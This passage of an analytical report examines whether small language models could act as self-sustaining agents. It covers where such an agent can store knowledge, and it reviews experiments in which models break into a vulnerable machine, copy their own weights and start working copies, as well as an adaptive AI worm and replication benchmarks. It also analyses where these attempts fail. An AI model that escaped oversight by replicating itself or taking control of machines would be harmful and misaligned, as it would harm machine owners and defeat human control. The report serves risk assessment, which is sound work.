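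Tan and colleagues estimate that a typical adapter with 40 million parameters, for a model with 7 billion, could hold about 80 million bits, or 10 MB. That is eight times the 1.25 MB estimated for an agent's operational facts. They extrapolated from models less than a quarter of the size, but they consider the estimate a lower bound because their figures kept rising with longer training. However, facts that the model can use in new wording may take more room than random sequences.

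Adapters are also inefficient as storage. At 16 bits per parameter, the adapter file would take up 80 MB, eight times the size of the data it holds. But an agent can recall the contents without searching or filling its context window.

Adapters are not well suited to storing exact details either. In another test, Tan and colleagues hid random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits, in a small model's training data and trained an adapter on the data three times. The adapter stored an average of 18.9 bits of each number that appeared four times in the data and 23.8 bits of each number that appeared 16 times. In the second case, the missing 2.6 bits leave as much uncertainty as a choice among about six equally likely numbers. An agent would do better to keep account numbers and payment addresses in a file.

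The same adapter stored none of the hidden numbers when trained by reinforcement learning instead. The model never guessed a number correctly, so it was never rewarded. An agent that learned only from rewards would have the same difficulty with arbitrary facts, however well it learned the task.

An agent could combine these stores. When Pouransari and colleagues gave their 410-million-parameter model both the memory bank and the Wikipedia library, its score rose to 45.7, higher than with either alone. An agent could likewise keep stable reference material in a local library and search the web only for prices and recent changes. It would then need fewer searches but would still depend on them.

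| Store | Size | Freshness | Speed | Dependence on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library of 4 billion tokens | 17 GB with a compressed index, 48 GB uncompressed | As old as the last update | About 0.2 to 2 seconds per search in published tests, plus reading time | Whoever compiles and updates it; nobody during use |
| Live web | Almost nothing on the machine | Current where sites keep their pages up to date | Varies with the connection, and some pages fail to load | Search companies, websites and a network connection for every lookup |
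| Memory bank | 9 to 42 GB in Apple's tests | Fixed when trained | Added about 5% to writing time on a data-centre card | A developer with large computing resources; nobody during use |
| Adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model | About 80 MB, holding an estimated 10 MB of data | Fixed when trained | No search needed | Whoever trains it; nobody during use |

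## What have small models done in replication tests, and where did they fail?

Facts, written procedures or a library help an agent only if its model can act on them through a long task. Several research teams have tested this by asking models to copy themselves to another computer. Small models have succeeded, but only when researchers had set up much of the job beforehand. Many of the failures seem to have happened because the model lost track of the task rather than because it lacked knowledge.

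### Palisade's results, milestone by milestone

The most detailed results, from May 2026, come from Air and colleagues at Palisade Research. They ran an agent on one machine and let it reach a second machine, which hosted a web application with a deliberate weakness. The agent had to take control of the second machine, transfer its own weights and harness there, and start a copy of itself. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

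Some runs ended early because the model refused the task on the grounds that it was unauthorized access. Qwen3.5-122B, the largest open-weight model in the test, refused in 77 of 124 runs. The table excludes refusals because they reflect willingness rather than ability. It shows the percentage of the remaining runs that reached each milestone.

| Model | Runs | Control of the target | Model files found | Weights copied | Working copy |
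|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58 | 56 | 56 | 33 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81 | 23 | 13 | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64 | 26 | 19 | 19 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 96 | 89 | 43 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 94 | 94 | 81 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100 | 97 | 22 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 81 |

The last four models run only on servers their developers control and can't copy their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead.

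The small models failed at different points. Qwen3.6-27B failed to gain control in 20 of its 48 runs. Once it had control, it almost always copied the weights, but it got the copy working in only 16 of the 27 runs that reached that stage. Qwen3.6-35B gained control more often but then rarely finished. In runs where the model gained control, Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy 57% of the time, Qwen3.5-122B 30% and Qwen3.6-35B 16%.

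Knowing more facts doesn't guarantee success. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 surely recall far more facts than any model that fits on a gaming PC. They almost always took control of the target but almost never got the copy running. They may have lacked facts about the Qwen model they had to install, which was probably newer than their training text. Later models from the same two developers did much better.

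Air and colleagues also tested whether copies of Qwen3.5-122B could attack a second and then a third target and copy themselves again. The copies took control of these targets in 94% and 96% of runs, but produced another working copy in only 9% and 6%. In a separate experiment, Qwen3.6-27B spread through a chain of four rented machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. The paper gives no success rate for such chains, so this one doesn't show that they succeed reliably. If each of the three copies had an independent one-in-three chance of working, all three would work about 4% of the time.

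### Does size explain the differences?

Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.6-35B have the same number of parameters and ran on the same hardware with the same harness. The newer model took control in 81% of runs, compared with 36% for the older one, a gap too large to be chance. The newer model also made working copies in 4 of 31 runs, compared with none of 25 for the older one, but that difference could be chance. In Bojie Li's tests, newer models of a given size recalled hardly more facts than older ones, so the improvement probably came from better training in using tools and carrying out tasks.

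Qwen3.6-27B also beat a model with 122 billion parameters, more than four times as many, by 33% to 19%. This doesn't firmly establish that the smaller model is better, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (about 22 to 47% for the smaller model and 10 to 33% for the larger one). The larger model also belonged to an older generation and used a different harness, with slightly different instructions for the copying stage. Still, the knowledge stored in its additional parameters gave it no visible advantage on this task.

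Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B make a cleaner comparison because they share a generation and a harness. The 27-billion-parameter model uses all its parameters for each token, while the 35-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion. The 35-billion-parameter model finished less often, though it should have finished more often if stored facts had been the limit. This is weak evidence, from one pair of models, that processing per token matters more than stored facts for finishing a long task.

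None of these tests used household hardware, and even Qwen3.6-27B ran on an 80 GB data-centre card. Air and colleagues argue that consumer hardware could achieve the same result, because the model is below the 40 billion parameters that Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives as the limit for the best gaming cards, but they did not test it on one. At 8 bits per parameter, the model would take 27 GB, nearly all of the 32 GB on an RTX 5090, one of those cards. At 4 bits it would fit easily but might make more mistakes. A card with less than 80 GB of memory also leaves less room for the context window, which was already a problem in these tests.

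### Missing knowledge or lost context?

Qwen3.5-122B took control of the target in 64% of runs but found the files it had to copy in only 26%. Those files were on the machine where the agent had started. Their location couldn't have been in the training data, and an agent can find them by searching the disk, so the drop isn't explained by how little knowledge a small model stores in its weights.

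Most of the failed runs failed before the search for the files began. The agent that took control had to start a second agent to do the copying. In 15 of 30 runs it never did, even though the prompt explained how and told it not to stop until it had. The agent may have lost track of its instructions because the record of the first stage had filled part of its context window, but Air and colleagues do not establish the cause. They attribute failures after the second agent had started mainly to full context windows and file transfers that timed out.

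The same thing happened when copies of the model attacked further targets. At the second target, the agent took control 107 times and started a second agent 57 times. At the third, it took control 90 times and started a second agent 29 times. Qwen3.6-35B started a second agent in 10 of 25 runs.

Qwen3.6-27B had no such trouble and started a second agent in 27 of 28 runs. Missing knowledge is a more plausible reason for its late failures, which came when it had to get the copied model running. That step depends on software versions and options, which models recall badly. But the milestones show only where these runs stopped, so they can't rule out a timeout or a full context window.

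### What the researchers supplied

The test gave the agent much of what it would otherwise have had to find or decide:

| Need | In the test | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | The prompt stated the goal and the main stages | A person has to set one, or the model has to form its own |
| Tools | A ready-made harness and standard Linux programs | The same, if whoever launched the agent included them |
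| A target | One named, reachable machine with a single deliberate weakness | The agent has to find one |
| Hardware | Suitable graphics cards and enough disk space on both machines | Few machines on the internet have them |
| Money and identity | Not needed | Needed to rent machines |
| Defenders | None | Owners, hosting companies and security software |
| Upkeep | None, as the test ended once the copies worked | Months of faults, updates and removals |

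Air and colleagues think that finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with graphics cards would probably be the main obstacle in practice.

The test mainly covered system administration, basic security and running a model, which are only some of the kinds of operational knowledge a self-sustaining agent needs. The agents never had to know a price, an account rule or an accepted form of identification. A success rate of 33% is therefore weak evidence about whether the same model could rent a server and keep it for six months.

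### Tests of single steps

Small models do better when they don't have to break into another machine first. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reported that Qwen2.5-32B, an older small model, had a 70% success rate at installing itself on a second machine it could already access. The nearest figure from Palisade's test is the 57% success rate of Qwen3.6-27B once it had control of the machine, though the tests differ in many ways.

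RepliBench tests each part of replication separately. According to Air and colleagues' summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 task groups, counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts worked. This measure is generous because a model that succeeds in 7% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten tries about half the time. RepliBench also did not test any model on all the parts in a row.

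*SOCK* tested eight models, most of them leading models of 2025, on five tasks that ranged from duplicating a file to copying it into a neighbouring container, which is an isolated compartment on the same computer. The models passed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper and faster model, passed all five tasks, while GPT-5 passed two. The agents copied their own program code, not a language model's weights, so the results provide little evidence about replication on a household computer. The benchmark also leaves out paying for computing power.

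### A worm that looks things up

A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built one around an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single 80 GB card. They withheld many details to avoid helping criminals. In 15 experiments on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm copied itself to an average of 20 of them within a week.

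In a preprint, Guan and colleagues hypothesize that small models did badly in earlier security tests mainly because their weights hold less knowledge, and that their reasoning was already good enough. Their harness therefore gave the model relevant information when it needed it. Three machines had weaknesses that became public only after the model's training ended. When the model had published information about those weaknesses in its context, it took control in 41 of 67 attempts.

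Outside information did not fix every failure. In two thirds of the failed attempts to take control of a machine, the agent identified the right weakness and chose a suitable method but wrote code that didn't work. Some of these errors may come from not remembering exact syntax, which the agent could look up. Others look like carelessness, such as failing to pass the result of one step to the next.

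Without help, the model kept making errors when it had to set up a copy of itself on an unfamiliar system, so the researchers wrote tools for the job. With these, it copied itself to 88% of the machines it controlled. The tools are outside help, like a curated skill file. Most copies also shared a pool of graphics cards that the researchers ran. In a separate test, the worm had to install the language model as well, and 22 of 32 attempts worked.

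The network was easy to attack because every machine had at least one planted weakness and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The experiments therefore don't show how well the worm would spread through a monitored network where most machines are secure.

### Writing a program that trains a successor

Hintze (2026) tested another form of replication in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. A model had to write a program that trains a tiny new model to produce that same program, rather than copy a file of weights. The tiny model can do nothing else, so the task tests programming and does not give a capable agent a way to spread. After each failure, the model writing the program received an error report and could try again, for up to five rounds.

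| Group | Models | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 9 | 5 |
| Open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, on a hosted service | 7 | 2 |
| Models with up to 30 billion parameters, run locally at 4 bits | 18 | 0 |

The two successful open-weight models were Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B. Hintze concludes that models small enough to run locally can't yet write such programs. That seems too strong, because both successful models fit on a good gaming PC when quantized to 4 bits. He didn't test any model both locally and remotely, so the local models' failures may come from quantization, smaller size or age. He also gave most models above 8 billion parameters only one conversation each. Qwen3.8-27B failed where its predecessor Qwen3.6-27B succeeded, which may be bad luck.

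The paper also measured how much survives when a new model is trained on an existing model's text instead of copying its weights. Hintze trained a new model on 2 billion tokens generated by Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest language models available, using the same design. This takes about three days on an RTX 5090, while copying the file takes minutes or hours and loses nothing. On a set of benchmarks, the new model kept about a third of the original's advantage over guessing. It was more likely to keep the facts that the original predicted with the most confidence, so a lineage that spread this way would probably lose its rarest knowledge first.

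### Why long tasks fail even when each step is easy

Suppose that a model gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, that the steps are independent and that it never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. The longest task it can complete with probability *s* then has

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps, a relation that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses to show how much small gains in accuracy are worth.

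| Success per step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Length at which the chance falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 36% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 steps |

Raising a model's per-step accuracy from 98% to 99% doubles the length of task it can handle, even though the gain looks trivial in a benchmark of single steps. This puts small models at a disadvantage. *LEAD* (2026) notes that larger models make fewer errors per step, although size alone doesn't stop errors from accumulating.

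Real agents don't follow this formula closely. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls it a useful starting assumption, not a confirmed law. Runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, because a mistake affects later steps. For example, an agent that has installed software in the wrong place is more likely to fail at every later step that uses it.

### Error messages and recovery

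Agents can also repair mistakes. If a model notices and fixes a share *r* of its errors, its effective success rate per step becomes

$$p + (1-p)\,r$$

If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, fixing half its errors has the same effect as raising its accuracy to 99%, so its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 36% to 61%. Fixing nine errors in ten raises that chance to 90%.

Many of these repairs are possible because computers print an error message when a command fails. The message often names the missing file or unknown option, which gives the model part of the knowledge it lacked. An agent that remembers software options poorly can still get a program running by trying a command, reading the error message and searching for it, but mistakes about account rules don't produce such a message.

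In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) measured how often a small model recovers from its errors without help. They ran Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks of tasks that require many tool calls, and had a larger model mark the errors. The model made an error in 19.5% of steps and later repaired 18.7% of those errors. It corrected every error in only 14.2% of the runs that contained any.

Those figures are discouraging for a phone-sized agent. A model that made errors in only 2% of steps but repaired the same small share of them as Qwen3-8B would complete 50 steps without a lasting error 44% of the time. Qwen3-8B made errors almost ten times that often, so by the same formula it would complete ten steps without a lasting error about 18% of the time. But Li and Cai raised its average scores on both benchmarks by training it on tasks resumed from points where it had gone wrong, with hints from a stronger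 model.

A harness can also help agents recover from failures. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the state of both the agent and its working environment at intervals. After a failure, the agent returns to an earlier point and tries again, with information about what went wrong. This raised several models' success rates on long engineering tasks. A harness can restore files and programs this way, but it can't reverse payments or reopen closed accounts.

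Another remedy is to reduce the number of decisions the model has to make. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models as players in an online survival game. The stronger agents increasingly wrote programs to run their characters and revised them when something went wrong, while the weaker ones mostly issued one command at a time. A script that works will usually work again, so using one gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake, though a small model may not be able to write one itself.

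### Trying again, and the limits of small coding agents

If attempts at a task were independent, retrying would solve most problems. A model with a 33% success rate would have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, and an 87% chance in five.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) shows why this is too optimistic. The study tested Gemma 4 Effective 4B as a coding agent at 4-bit precision, mostly on an RTX 5090, making it one of the few agent experiments on hardware a household might own. Each task was to fix a reported problem in a public Python project, and hidden tests checked whether the agent had fixed it.

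The model solved about one task in five. On one set of 128 tasks, it made eight attempts at each. If every attempt had had the same 20% chance of success, the model would have failed every time on about 21 tasks and succeeded every time on almost none. It actually failed every time on 83 and succeeded every time on 10, so retrying could make a difference only on the other 35. On most of the 83 unsolved tasks, the model lacked some knowledge or skill that another attempt didn't provide.

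Gemma 4 31B did considerably better, solving 37 to 44 of 70 tasks in each of six arrangements. Its tasks differed from the smaller agent's, so the comparison doesn't measure exactly how much the extra parameters help. Nguyen found no reliable difference among the six arrangements. Three changes to the smaller agent looked promising in early trials, with gains of up to 6.2 points, but none passed a second test on new tasks. AI agents wrote the code and ran the experiments, with a person approving machine use and releases, but the results of every run are public.

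An agent that has to maintain its own software needs this kind of skill. If it can fix only a fifth of the problems it meets, it will eventually meet one it can't fix, however often it tries. Copies of the same model would probably get stuck at the same place. The worm that Guan and colleagues built benefited from repeated attempts by different copies, but those copies sometimes found useful information on other machines, and trying again helps more when the agent has learned something since the last attempt.

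### Security researchers' objections

Several specialists thought the reaction to Palisade's results was out of proportion. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence calls the experiment a sequence of fairly standard break-in tasks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School describes the agent as "a worm with a planner attached".

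Their main practical objection is the size of the models. Traditional worms are tiny, whereas Qwen3.5-122B took up 119 GB, and moving that much data through a company's network would probably attract attention. Watkins adds that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate at present because it needs so much hardware.

This objection is much weaker for small models. Uploading 119 GB over a home connection at 20 megabits per second takes about 13 hours, but uploading a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes an hour and a half. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Such a download looks like something a hobbyist might do, and few households monitor their traffic.

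Air and colleagues also argue that copies could spread faster than defenders respond. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant found that companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. But a running language model is harder to hide than most intrusions because it fills a graphics card's memory and keeps the card busy. The owner of a gaming PC might notice as soon as a game ran badly.

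A harder objection to answer is that the targets were deliberately weak. The machines had no defences, and the login details were in places where real applications rarely keep them. Air and colleagues accept this and reply that their contribution concerns what happens after the break-in. That is fair, but the 33% success rate was still measured in a prepared exercise.

Watkins considers criminals who use AI agents a more realistic near-term concern than a model acting alone. The tests also resemble that case more closely. A criminal could supply a goal, a harness, money, accounts and tested scripts, and could step in when a copy got stuck, so the model would need to know far less. There is less evidence about models acting alone. According to Air and colleagues, AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests.
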